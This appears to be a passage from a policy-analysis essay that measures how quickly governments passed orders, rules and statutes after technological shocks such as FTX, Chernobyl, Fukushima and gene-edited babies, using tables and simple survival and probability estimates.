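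Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on MiCA on 30 June 2022, seven weeks after Terra collapsed. The collapse may have made the last compromises easier. The member states' ambassadors endorsed the final text on 5 October, a month before FTX failed, so that failure cannot have shaped it. Parliament held its final vote in April 2023, and the licensing rules for exchanges applied from the end of 2024.

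FTX's failure contributed almost nothing to the European Union's comprehensive law, which was already in progress, even though that vote came only 163 days later. Any list of past responses needs the date when someone first proposed each measure. Otherwise, the places that were already legislating will seem to have responded fastest.

### The United States: prosecutions first

In 2022 the United States had no federal license for crypto exchanges. A committee of the House of Representatives announced on 16 November that it would hold a hearing on FTX. On 12 December, 34 days after FTX stopped withdrawals, police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried at the request of the US government. A New York jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors relied on existing law, as they had in the Morris worm case.

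The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and other investments, sued Kwon and his company in February 2023. Kwon later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in New York, where a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in December 2025. The SEC also sued companies that had not failed. In June 2023 it sued Binance and Coinbase, two of the largest exchanges, for operating without registering.

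Three months before FTX failed, senators from both parties introduced a bill to have the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets, regulate trading in bitcoin and similar tokens. Bankman-Fried had lobbied for it. After his arrest, few legislators wanted to be associated with the bill, and it went no further. The crisis ended the bill's chances instead of improving them, because its best-known supporter had caused the crisis.

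The first major federal law on crypto was the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, 980 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The act covers stablecoins used for payments (Linklaters, 2025). Issuers need a license, must back their coins fully and must disclose how holders can get their money back.

Recording the act as a 980-day response to FTX would be a mistake, because FTX's customers lost money when the exchange took their deposits, and the act does not regulate exchanges. It is more relevant to Terra, since a coin designed like TerraUSD could not meet the act's requirement for full backing. It is also relevant to the fall of the stablecoin USDC below 90 cents in March 2023, which happened because part of its reserves was in a failing bank. House negotiators began drafting a stablecoin bill before FTX failed.

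The other reason is the 2024 election. The crypto industry spent heavily on it, and Trump promised to make the United States the "crypto capital of the planet". The government that signed the GENIUS Act wanted the industry to grow, which is a different motive from protecting people after a fraud. Without the election, Congress might have taken longer or passed a stricter law. FTX's failure might have delayed legislation by making crypto embarrassing to support.

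The wider bill, the CLARITY Act, would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC and require exchanges to register. The House passed it on 17 July 2025, the day before Trump signed the GENIUS Act. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that opponents thought the bill's rules too lenient, and that critics objected to giving most of the control to the CFTC, by far the smaller agency.

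On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the Clarity Act, short of the 60 votes it needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Davis-Diver (2026) points out in *The Big Crypto Whiff* that the industry's record spending on the midterm elections had not been enough. Democrats then won both chambers in November. The bill will die on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first, which Daodu (2026) considers unlikely in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*. House Democrats are discussing a broader bill for the next Congress. More than four years after FTX failed, no federal statute sets rules for crypto exchanges as such.

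The table counts days from the dates on which the public learned of each collapse:

| Government and shock | First official act | First binding measure | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Mt. Gox | 9 days | 819 days | 819 days |
| Japan, Coincheck | 3 days | 3 days | 490 days |
| South Korea, Terra | about two weeks | 417 days | 417 days |
| Japan, FTX | 2 days | 2 days | none, existing law applied |
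| United States, FTX | 8 days | none on exchanges | none on exchanges |

The Japanese rows are the most useful because the country stayed the same while its law changed. Before the 2016 law, the government took 819 days to impose a binding requirement on anyone. Afterward it took two or three days. The number of Japanese victims explains some of the difference between Mt. Gox and Coincheck, but not how the regulator could act so early on FTX Japan. It ordered the exchange to stop trading before its parent company had filed for bankruptcy, which it could do only because parliament had already given it the power.

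### Was enforcement the right response?

Critics call the American approach regulation by enforcement because an agency makes policy by suing particular companies instead of publishing rules for everyone in advance. Its defenders can reasonably argue that stealing customers' deposits was already a crime, and that prosecutors convicted Bankman-Fried in less than a year. Gary Gensler, who led the SEC from 2021 to 2025, maintained that most tokens were securities under existing law and that the companies refused to comply. He relied on a 1946 Supreme Court test, which covers investments of money in a common enterprise by people who expect to profit from others' work.

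Some economists also opposed new rules because a license might make crypto look safe. Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz argued shortly after FTX failed that governments should keep crypto out of the banking system and let it burn. FTX's failure did little damage to ordinary finance, although two American banks with many crypto customers closed in March 2023. Moving quickly was also risky because the bill closest to passing in November 2022 was the one Bankman-Fried had supported, and a Congress in a hurry might have enacted it.

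The case against enforcement is that it comes after customers have lost their money. FTX's Japanese customers did much better than its other customers because of a rule. This comparison is slightly unfair to the United States, because most of FTX's customers used an offshore exchange that did not accept Americans and that an American license would not have bound directly. FTX's smaller American exchange is the fairer comparison, and it also went into the bankruptcy. New York State, which has licensed crypto companies since 2015, had not licensed it.

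Lawsuits also clarified the law slowly. In July 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that the company Ripple had not sold securities when it sold tokens to the public through exchanges. Eighteen days later another judge in the same court rejected that reasoning in the case against Kwon's company. In 2022 Coinbase had asked the SEC to write rules, but the SEC refused. In January 2025 an appeals court held that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal.

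Enforcement's greatest weakness was that a new administration could easily end it. Under Trump, the SEC dropped its cases against Coinbase in February 2025 and Binance that May, so no higher court decided whether Gensler had been right. PYMNTS's *Clarity Act Impasse Leaves Regulators Setting Crypto Policy* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the agencies were making crypto policy themselves while Congress was stuck. A later administration could reverse that policy too.

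Enforcement was a good response to the fraud but a poor substitute for rules about how exchanges hold their customers' money. A prosecution makes it look as though the government has dealt with the problem. Bankman-Fried's 25-year sentence may deter other founders, but it doesn't require anyone to keep customers' tokens in a separate account. Japan's order to FTX Japan did more for the customers it covered, though it received far less attention.

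## Nuclear accidents, gene-edited babies and shocks that changed little

Sputnik, Dolly, the Morris worm and the failure of FTX are famous partly because governments acted, so a forecast based only on them is biased toward predicting action. The remedy is to choose cases by the size of the surprise, before looking at the response. A researcher could list cases from newspaper front pages in the first week after each event, or by a measure of the event itself, such as the number of people harmed, but would then have to keep every case on the list, however little governments did in response.

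Governments look less responsive in evidence collected this way. In the study of 85 countries by Nohrstedt and colleagues, countries whose natural disasters were worse than usual reported slightly less progress on disaster policy than the others. The relationship was very weak, and the governments graded themselves. *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform* describes a research poster that made a similar count for AI, tracing 185 published findings that were each about a named AI company. One led to binding action. Most such findings surprise nobody outside the field, so real shocks should lead to binding action more often, but a list of successes can't show how much more often.

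Even famous disasters may change fewer votes than people assume. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007) studied how members of the US House of Representatives voted after five disasters, including the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. According to a summary, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), the study compared votes on 15 bills that followed the disasters with votes on 380 pieces of environmental legislation from 1973 to 2002. On average, members were less likely to support the bills tied to the disasters. Liberals from the Northeast were the most likely to increase their support. The bills that follow a disaster may be stricter than usual, in which case a member could vote no without having become less worried.

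Nuclear accidents are useful here because we can compare their severity on an international scale from 1 to 7, based mainly on how much radiation escaped and how badly the plant was damaged. Three Mile Island rates 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima rate 7. We can also use the scale to find severe accidents that few people remember. On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym. The accident rates 6, but the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989, so there was no public alarm to respond to.

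### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Instruments indicated that it had closed, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. About 140,000 people left their homes, although the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average extra radiation dose for the two million people nearby at about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

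The regulator, the NRC, already had the powers it needed. On 1 April, four days after the accident, it sent plant owners a bulletin asking for certain checks (NRC's *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979)). Between 7 and 17 May it ordered every reactor of similar design to shut down, or stay shut, until its owner had made urgent improvements. The orders affected seven operating reactors, and the last got permission to restart on 6 July, according to a letter from the NRC to Thad Cochran, a member of Congress. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until 1985.

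President Carter created a commission of inquiry on 11 April, two weeks after the accident. *Executive Order 12130* (Carter, 1979) limited it to twelve members, and John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, led it. Congress gave it the power to compel testimony in a law that Carter signed on 23 May, according to the commission's *Commission Operations and Methodology*. The law came 56 days after the accident, but it only helped the investigation. Measuring the response only by the number of days to a statute would give this law the same weight as the one that created NASA.

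In October Kemeny's commission recommended replacing the five commissioners who ran the regulator with a single administrator. In December Carter agreed that the commission had found serious shortcomings in both government and industry, but he kept the five commissioners and changed the chairman (Carter (1979), in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks*). Over the following years the regulator tightened its rules on operator training, equipment and emergency drills. It also expanded a program, authorized in 1977, that stationed its inspectors at plants.

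In December 1979 the power companies responded too, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. Its founding doesn't count as an official act because it isn't a government body, but the institute may have done as much for safety as many of the rules.

Reactor construction in the United States was declining before the accident, which many people also credit with ending it. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of all the reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, and the industry already had serious economic problems. Forecasters can therefore overestimate the effect of a shock even when real action followed it.

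### Chernobyl, 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The public learned of it on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant detected radiation and Sweden pressed Moscow for an explanation. Within five months, governments had adopted two binding conventions. One requires countries to warn others of accidents whose radiation may cross borders, and the other sets out how countries request and provide emergency help.

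Work on both conventions had started years before. In June 1982 a group of experts advised the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, that more cooperation on accidents was needed, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The agency published voluntary guidelines on emergency help in 1984 and on warnings in 1985. After the explosion, its board called in government experts. Experts from 62 countries drafted both texts within five weeks, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*.

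Governments adopted the conventions on 26 September, 151 days after the public learned of the accident. Fifty countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed immediately. The convention on warnings took effect on 27 October, and the one on assistance the following February.

The speed came partly from leaving out difficult issues. The Los Angeles Times article *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that the conference set aside proposals to cover accidents with nuclear weapons and to require reports of smaller accidents. A country that has an accident can ask other governments to keep its information confidential. Hans Blix, head of the IAEA, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today."

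Neither convention would have prevented the explosion, because neither covers safe operation or accident prevention (GAO, *Nuclear Power Safety*). An expert group drafted a convention on those subjects between May 1992 and February 1994 (IAEA), and governments adopted it that June, more than eight years after Chernobyl. Governments therefore responded quickly where a text already existed, and slowly where they would have had to let others judge how they ran their reactors.

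### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The strongest reaction outside Japan came from Germany, about 9,000 kilometers away.

On 14 March the German government announced a moratorium and ordered safety reviews of all its plants (BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety). The seven oldest reactors stopped running within days. Less than two weeks after the announcement, the Green party made large gains in the Baden-Württemberg state election and went on to lead the government there. Chancellor Angela Merkel's ethics commission concluded that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, agreed on 30 June by 513 votes to 79 (Umweltbundesamt, the environment agency). The law took effect on 6 August, 148 days after the accident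 (BMUV, the environment ministry).

Most of the policy behind this apparently sudden reversal was more than ten years old. IAEA's *Germany 2011* (2011) describes an agreement, reached in 2000 and made law in 2002, between an earlier government and the power companies to phase out nuclear energy. Merkel's coalition had extended the lives of the reactors only in late 2010. After Fukushima it cancelled the extension, returned to the older plan and added fixed closing dates.

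The plan then lasted through three changes of government. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023, after a delay of three and a half months during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The costs included about €2.4 billion in compensation to power companies, which the government agreed to in 2021. The phase-out is still disputed. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers wrote to the government asking it to restart reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). In November, Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported on experts who want a change of course.

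Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident was unusual. Switzerland decided not to replace its reactors and Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power, while France and Britain kept their programs. Japan closed its reactors for inspection, created a new regulator in 2012 and later restarted some of them. A forecaster who treated Germany as typical would expect a distant accident to end a country's nuclear industry, but that happened in very few of the roughly thirty countries with nuclear plants.

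The international response to Fukushima was weak, although the accident had the same rating as Chernobyl and the same agency, the IAEA, handled both. At a ten-day meeting in Vienna soon after the accident, states promised to complete safety reviews and to reconsider their protection against events such as tsunamis (Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl, and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms*). That September, the IAEA's members endorsed an action plan that was not legally binding. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 nuclear safety convention to bind countries to stricter standards, but in February 2015 the parties instead adopted a declaration, which was not legally binding either.

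### Gene-edited babies, 2018

On 25 November 2018 the public learned that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of human embryos and that twin girls had been born from them. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Scientists almost unanimously condemned the experiment because safer ways to prevent infection existed and the editing might have caused changes that the girls could pass on to their own children.

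China's health authorities ordered an investigation the next day, and on 29 November the science ministry told those involved to stop work. But the health ministry guidelines from 2003 that He had broken banned the procedure without a criminal penalty. As with the worm and FTX, prosecutors had to use a law written for something else. They charged him with practicing medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

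China's legislature closed the gap on 26 December 2020, 762 days after the news, by amending the criminal law. Implanting gene-edited or cloned human embryos became an offense punishable by up to seven years in prison. A scandal about gene editing thus also led China to adopt a criminal ban on cloning babies, which the United States still lacks. The amendment doesn't restrict laboratory research, and Feinstein's failed 1998 bill drew roughly the same line. In China, no organized opposition was able to block the amendment.

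Other governments did little. The World Health Organization (WHO) formed an expert committee, which in 2021 recommended a registry of research and better ways to report misconduct, but not a treaty. Congress had barred the FDA from considering trials of this kind since December 2015, and it renewed that rule. Many other countries already had bans. This is a reason to be careful when counting inaction, since a country whose law already covers the danger has less to do.

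### Covid-19 and research on dangerous viruses

It isn't clear whether the pandemic was a technological shock. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus reached people from animals or through a research-related accident. The possibility of an accident was enough to raise questions about gain-of-function research, in which scientists study how a virus could become dangerous by altering it in ways that may make it more infectious or deadly.

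The United States had regulated this research before, after a much smaller scare. In summer 2014 the public learned that federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Nobody became ill. About four months later, in October, the White House paused federal funding for such experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual projects.

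The response to Covid-19, which killed more than seven million people by official counts, took much longer. A December 2022 law barred the US health department from funding work on potential pandemic viruses in certain foreign countries. In May 2024 the White House published a broader review policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. The White House science office missed its 120-day deadline for writing that policy.

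Trump's order came 1,952 days after China first reported the outbreak. The election explains its timing better than the virus does, since the new administration had endorsed the theory that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident a few weeks before the order. Like Clinton's cloning memorandum, the order worked mainly through federal funding.

China passed a biosecurity law that covers laboratory safety 291 days after the first reports of Covid-19, in October 2020. But the legislature had received the first draft in October 2019, before anyone had reported a case.

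### Surprises without new rules

Balleisen and colleagues name Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy among the crises that changed little. Computer security provides technological examples. In May 2017 attackers used a program called WannaCry to lock the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to release them. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, puts the worldwide cost at around $8 billion and the cost to Britain's National Health Service at £92 million. Britain reorganized how it handles such emergencies. The United States and later the European Union imposed sanctions on people or companies they linked to the attack. These measures were binding, but they punished suspects and did not require anyone to make computers more secure.

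Meltdown and Spectre come closer to a shock with no binding result. On 3 January 2018 researchers announced that these two design flaws in most of the world's modern processors could let a program read passwords and other secrets from a computer's memory. CERT, the team set up after the Morris worm, at first advised people to replace their processors. A US Senate committee held a hearing that July, but no government appears to have issued a binding rule in response.

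There were several reasons. Nobody could identify a victim. The chip companies had known about the flaws for about six months and had fixes ready or nearly ready, and the public lost interest once the fixes arrived. No agency had the authority to regulate how companies design processors, and few officials would have known what to require. Legislators were annoyed that the companies had not told the US government in advance, but they had no earlier bill to revive.

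### Five conditions for an international agreement

These cases make it possible to check an existing account of when a shock leads countries to cooperate. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer, and Covid-19. It proposed that agreement is more likely when five conditions hold beforehand:

- **Existing institutions.** A trusted body can bring countries together and draft a text.
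- **Clear attribution.** The evidence of what caused the harm is unambiguous.
- **Cross-border harm.** The damage reaches several countries.
- **Aligned politics.** Governments' incentives favor cooperation.
- **Available solutions.** Someone has a technical fix or a policy ready.

The table applies them to those four cases and three others. The ratings are rough judgments, and a reasonable person could change several.

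| Shock | Institution | Attribution | Cross-border harm | Politics | Solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | yes | yes | no | no | partly | voluntary programs |
| Ozone hole | yes | not yet | yes | mostly | partly | binding protocol, 28 months |
| Chernobyl | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | two binding conventions, 151 days |
| Fukushima | yes | yes | slight | no | partly | non-binding plan |
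| WannaCry | no | after months | yes | no | yes | almost none |
| Gene-edited babies | partly | yes | no | no | partly | expert advice |
| Covid-19 | yes | no | yes | no | partly | binding agreement, over five years |

Chernobyl fits best, and its contrast with Three Mile Island and Fukushima is what the five conditions would lead one to expect. The ozone case fits less well. British scientists reported the hole in May 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, in September 1987. Researchers were still flying through the hole to find out whether those chemicals had caused it, so governments acted before the cause was clear. The Option Space's explanation includes the substitutes made by the chemical company DuPont, but DuPont did not promise to stop making the ozone-depleting chemicals until March 1988.

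Covid-19 fits the conditions less well. WHO members adopted a binding pandemic agreement in May 2025, even though the virus's origin was disputed and the major powers were blaming each other. The Option Space notes that the agreement took over three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. The agreement also puts no specific limits on virus research. The absence of some conditions may therefore delay and weaken an agreement without preventing it.

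Aligned politics is the column that best separates the quick agreements from the rest. Like a policy window, though, it is much easier to recognize afterward than in advance. In April 1986, a forecaster could have checked that the IAEA existed and had published guidelines, but could only have guessed that the Soviet Union would sign.

The Option Space also compares only four main cases, although its five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways. It chose these cases because they were well documented, often came up in discussions of AI, and differed in how much cooperation followed, so a case's fame and the response to it both affected whether it was included. The paper acknowledges this and calls its findings a rough map, not a predictive model.

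Chatham House reached an overlapping list from the financial crash of 2007–08, WannaCry and Covid-19, the last of which The Option Space had also studied. Both lists include existing institutions and aligned incentives, which is some reason to trust those two. Chatham House also expects more from shocks that hurt all the major powers equally, but Chernobyl does not fit that pattern. It contaminated the Soviet Union and much of Europe, and it produced the fastest agreement in the table although it hardly touched the United States.

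## How fast governments act and what they reach for

International agreements need the consent of many governments, so most responses to a shock begin at the national level. The table shows the timing of 15 national responses to 13 shocks, in days from when the public learned of each shock. A plus sign marks a censored case, in which the outcome had not happened by the end of observation on 5 December 2026, so only a minimum waiting time is known.

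| Shock and government | First official act | First binding measure | Statute | Main instruments | Ready-made proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, US | 34 | 35 | 298 | money, new agencies | yes |
| Dolly, US | 2 | 10 | 10,878+ | inquiry, funding ban | partly |
| Dolly, Britain | unclear | 1,746 | 1,746 | old law, then a ban | partly |
| Morris worm, US | 6 | 2,141 | 2,141 | expert team, prosecution | no |
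| Cyberporn, US | 28 | 227 | 227 | criminal law | yes |
| Mt. Gox, Japan | 9 | 819 | 819 | licensing | no |
| Coincheck, Japan | 3 | 3 | 490 | orders, inspections | no |
| Terra, South Korea | about 14 | 417 | 417 | prosecution, new rules | yes |
| FTX, US | 8 | 1,488+ | 1,488+ | prosecution, lawsuits | yes, but discredited |
| FTX, Japan | 2 | 2 | none, existing law applied | orders | not needed |
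| Three Mile Island, US | 2 | 40 | 56 (narrow) | inquiry, shutdown orders | no |
| Fukushima, Germany | 3 | within 7 | 148 | shutdowns, phase-out | yes |
| Gene-edited babies, China | 1 | 4 | 762 | inquiry, prosecution | no |
| WannaCry, US | unclear | 3,494+ | 3,494+ | sanctions | no |
| Meltdown and Spectre, US | 189 | 3,258+ | 3,258+ | hearing | no |

Some entries are judgments. Arrests, lawsuits and sanctions do not count as binding measures because they impose requirements only on the suspects. The statute column gives the first law aimed at the danger the shock exposed. Congress has passed cybersecurity laws since WannaCry, for example, but mainly in response to later attacks. Research on dangerous viruses has no row because the shocks of 2014 and 2020 overlap and the pandemic may not have been a technological shock. The European Union's crypto law has no row either, because it was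 nearly finished when FTX failed.

Sorted by the horizons that matter most to a forecaster, the table looks like this:

| Time since the shock | First official act (13 dated rows) | Binding measure (15 rows) | Statute (15 rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| One month | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Six months | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| One year | 13 | 8 | 4 |

Governments usually respond formally within a month, but a formal response can be as little as Japan's government telling parliament that it planned no law on bitcoin.

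The binding measures fall into two groups. Seven came within 40 days, all from a president, ministry or regulator using existing powers. The other five were all statutes, and the first came on day 227. So a government that cannot bind anyone under existing law will probably take many months to do so, and a forecast of "a few months" would fall in the gap between the two groups.

Emergency action can be faster still. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), a proposal for handling AI incidents, collects examples from other fields. The US aviation regulator closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane striking the World Trade Center in 2001. Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours into the Three Mile Island accident (the two-day entry in the table). The Soviet Union evacuated the town nearest Chernobyl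 after 36 hours. These times are measured from the event. The Soviet evacuation came before the outside world knew of the accident, so its waiting time would be negative if measured from the day the public learned.

### Why unfinished cases matter

Ten of the 15 rows have a statute, and the median wait among those ten is about 454 days, or 15 months. Slow cases are the most likely to have no statute yet. Counting the other five rows as longer waits raises the median to 819 days, or 27 months. Leaving them out therefore makes governments look almost twice as fast as they are, and raises the share with a statute in the first year from 4 in 15 to 4 in 10.

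The opposite mistake is to assume that nothing will ever happen in unfinished cases. Congress did not pass a law on crypto exchanges in the first 1,488 days after FTX stopped withdrawals, but it may still do so.

In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to use exactly that much information. Medical researchers use it constantly, because some patients are still alive when a trial ends. A Kaplan-Meier survival curve shows the share of cases still waiting at each point in time. It starts at 100% and drops each time the outcome happens:

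S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every outcome up to time t

nᵢ is the number of cases still waiting just before an outcome, and dᵢ is the number that reach it at that time. A censored case counts toward nᵢ until observation of it ends, and removing it then doesn't lower the curve. The curve below covers six cases: Sputnik, Dolly, the worm, cyberporn and FTX in the United States, and Terra in South Korea.

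| Day | What happened | Still waiting just before | Share without a statute afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 | US online indecency law | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 298 | US space act | 5 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 417 | South Korean crypto law | 4 | 67% × 3/4 = 50% |
| 1,488 | observation of FTX ends | 3 | 50%, no drop |
| 2,141 | US computer crime amendment | 2 | 50% × 1/2 = 25% |

The Dolly case is still unresolved at the end, so the curve stays at 25%. The method assumes that cases no longer under observation have the same prospects as those that are. That is a strong assumption after day 1,488, when only the Dolly and worm cases remain and a single statute about computer viruses halves the curve. The earlier part of the curve is more reliable.

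Across all 15 rows, the share without a statute falls to 73% after one year and 47% after 819 days. No case drops out of observation before then, so this part of the curve is a simple count. Only seven rows remain after that, too few to support an estimate.

A law can also take effect long after it is passed. South Korea's National Assembly voted on day 417. The Financial Services Commission's *The Act on the Protection of Virtual Asset Users to Take Effect* (2024) dates the law's enactment to 18 July 2023 (day 435), and it took effect on day 802. A forecast that South Korea would have rules within 18 months would have been right only if it meant the vote rather than the date the rules took effect.

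### The chance of a statute within a year

Two of the six cases, Sputnik and cyberporn, led to a statute within a year. That is 33%, but six cases are too few to trust the raw share. If none of the six had led to a statute that quickly, the raw share would be 0%, implying that a quick statute is impossible.

Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. It starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjusts the estimate using the observed cases. After s successes in n cases, the estimated chance of success in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For two successes in six cases, this gives 3/8, or 37.5%.

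The same reasoning gives a range for the true rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing two successes and four failures is proportional to p²(1 − p)⁴. Plotted against p, this chance forms a curve that peaks at 33% and has a long tail to the right, which raises its average to 37.5%. About 5% of the area under the curve lies below 13% and another 5% above 66%, so the 90% range is about 13% to 66%. Six cases show little more than that a statute within a year is neither nearly certain nor extremely rare.

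One doubtful case can change the estimate a lot. The Senate had voted for the online indecency bill before the *Time* story appeared, so a strict reader might not count that law as a response. That would lower the estimate to 2/8, or 25%. South Korea's vote missed the one-year limit by 52 days, so a 14-month limit would raise the estimate to 4/8, or 50%.

The full table has four statutes within a year, in 15 rows. The estimate is 5/17, or 29%, with a 90% range of 13% to 48%. Reclassifying one row changes the estimate by 1/(n + 2), which was 12.5 percentage points with six cases and is about 6 points with 15. Several rows are open to argument:

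| Change to the table | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Ignore the Three Mile Island law, which only helped the inquiry | 24% |
| Start Britain's cloning clock at the High Court ruling of 2001 | 35% |
| Add the EU's crypto law as a response to FTX | 33% |
| Add the US responses to the 2014 laboratory scare and Covid-19 | 26% |

Ignoring the Three Mile Island law is probably the most defensible of these changes. Without it, the range is 9% to 42%.

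The true uncertainty is wider than these ranges because the calculation treats the 15 rows as independent, though eight are American, three are Japanese, and Dolly and FTX each appear twice. Most are also famous cases, which probably pushes the estimate up. A dozen or so cases are enough to support a range, such as "between one in ten and one in two", and a ranking, such as "a binding order is more likely than a statute in the first year", but too few to distinguish a 24% chance of a statute from a 29% chance.

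For the same reason, a forecaster should not put the chance of a statute within a month at zero just because no row has one. The rule of succession gives 1/17, or about 6%. Legislatures can move that fast when they have to. Britain banned reproductive cloning 19 days after the court ruling, and Congress passed its first coronavirus spending in two days.

### Checking the table against published figures

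The closest published check on the statute column is Romano's (2024) *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, which tests the claim that Congress always responds to a financial crisis with a law that increases regulation. Romano took 25 important banking statutes enacted between 1927 and 2010 from a list by the US agency that insures bank deposits. Ten of them were enacted during one of three crises or within two years of its end.

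Those crisis periods cover 21 of the 84 years, so 40% of the statutes passed in a quarter of the years, about twice the rate of calm years. A regression on whether each year saw a statute also shows a link between crises and legislation that is unlikely to be due to chance. Romano also finds that the ten crisis statutes cluster in time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study defines crisis statutes by their closeness to a crisis.

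All three banking crises led to statutes, which the technological shocks did less consistently. The statutes took time, though. The crises began in 1929, 1984 and 2007, and the first listed statutes came in 1933, 1987 and 2008. Banking crises also build up over months or years and harm almost every voter, so they are a poor comparison for a shock like the cloning of a sheep.

Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, measured a law's importance by how often other documents cite it, much as a search engine ranks web pages. By this measure, crises explain the timing of major securities laws well but the timing of banking laws much less well. Romano considers a related list of banking statutes unsuitable for testing the claim. Two careful studies linking crises to laws in the same country can disagree because they start from different lists of laws. The technology table is no more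 reliable, since a single judgment can shift it by six points.

Ordinary law-making in the European Union usually takes more than a year. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) found that laws agreed at first reading, the quickest route, took 17 months on average in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, while laws that went to a second reading took 39 months. An EU law that arrives within a year of a shock will therefore almost always be one that the Commission had proposed before the shock, as happened with crypto.

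US rulemaking figures show the same two speeds as the binding measures in the table. Agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and invite comments before they can issue a final one. They can skip this step if they have "good cause", such as when waiting would endanger the public. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers 1,177 major rules, those with the largest economic effects, from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them, or 11%, as interim or direct final rules without a prior draft. Outside the pandemic years, they issued between two and ten such rules a year, but they issued 55 in response to Covid-19.

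This shortcut is a reasonable but imperfect measure of how often agencies treat something as urgent. Eleven of the 128 were energy department standards that met no objections, and many of the pandemic rules carried out loan programs that Congress had just created. An earlier GAO audit found that about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 had no prior draft. That audit probably counted more kinds of rule, so the difference between the two figures doesn't prove that agencies have become more careful.

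Ordinary rulemaking is slow. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the US workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to issue a standard from 1981 to 2010, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. Experts and officials blamed the delays on extra procedural requirements, shifting priorities and strict review by the courts.

Laws that tell an agency to write rules add a further delay. The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020) describes a study of almost 350 laws that gave the US Interior Department new rulemaking powers. When a law gave narrow instructions, the median time to a draft rule was just over a year. Among laws that left the department more discretion, fewer than 20% had produced a draft after two years. A vague law passed in the rush after a shock may therefore not bind anyone for a long time.

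### The usual order of instruments

A typical response starts with a statement and an inquiry. An order or a funding rule follows if someone has the power to issue one, then enforcement under old law, voluntary commitments, a new agency and finally a statute. The cases give these times, in days:

| Instrument | When it first appeared |
|---|---|
| Inquiry or hearing | gene-edited babies 1, Dolly 2, worm 6, FTX (US) 8, Three Mile Island 14, cyberporn 28, Sputnik 52, Meltdown 189 |
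| Order or funding rule | FTX (Japan) 2, Coincheck 3, gene-edited babies 4, Fukushima within 7, Dolly 10, Sputnik 35, Three Mile Island 40 |
| Arrest or criminal investigation | Terra about 14, FTX (US) 34 |
| Voluntary commitments | Dolly 10, Mt. Gox about 110, Three Mile Island about 250 |
| New public body | worm 12, Sputnik 126 (ARPA) and 298 (NASA) |
| Statute | 56 to 2,141 |

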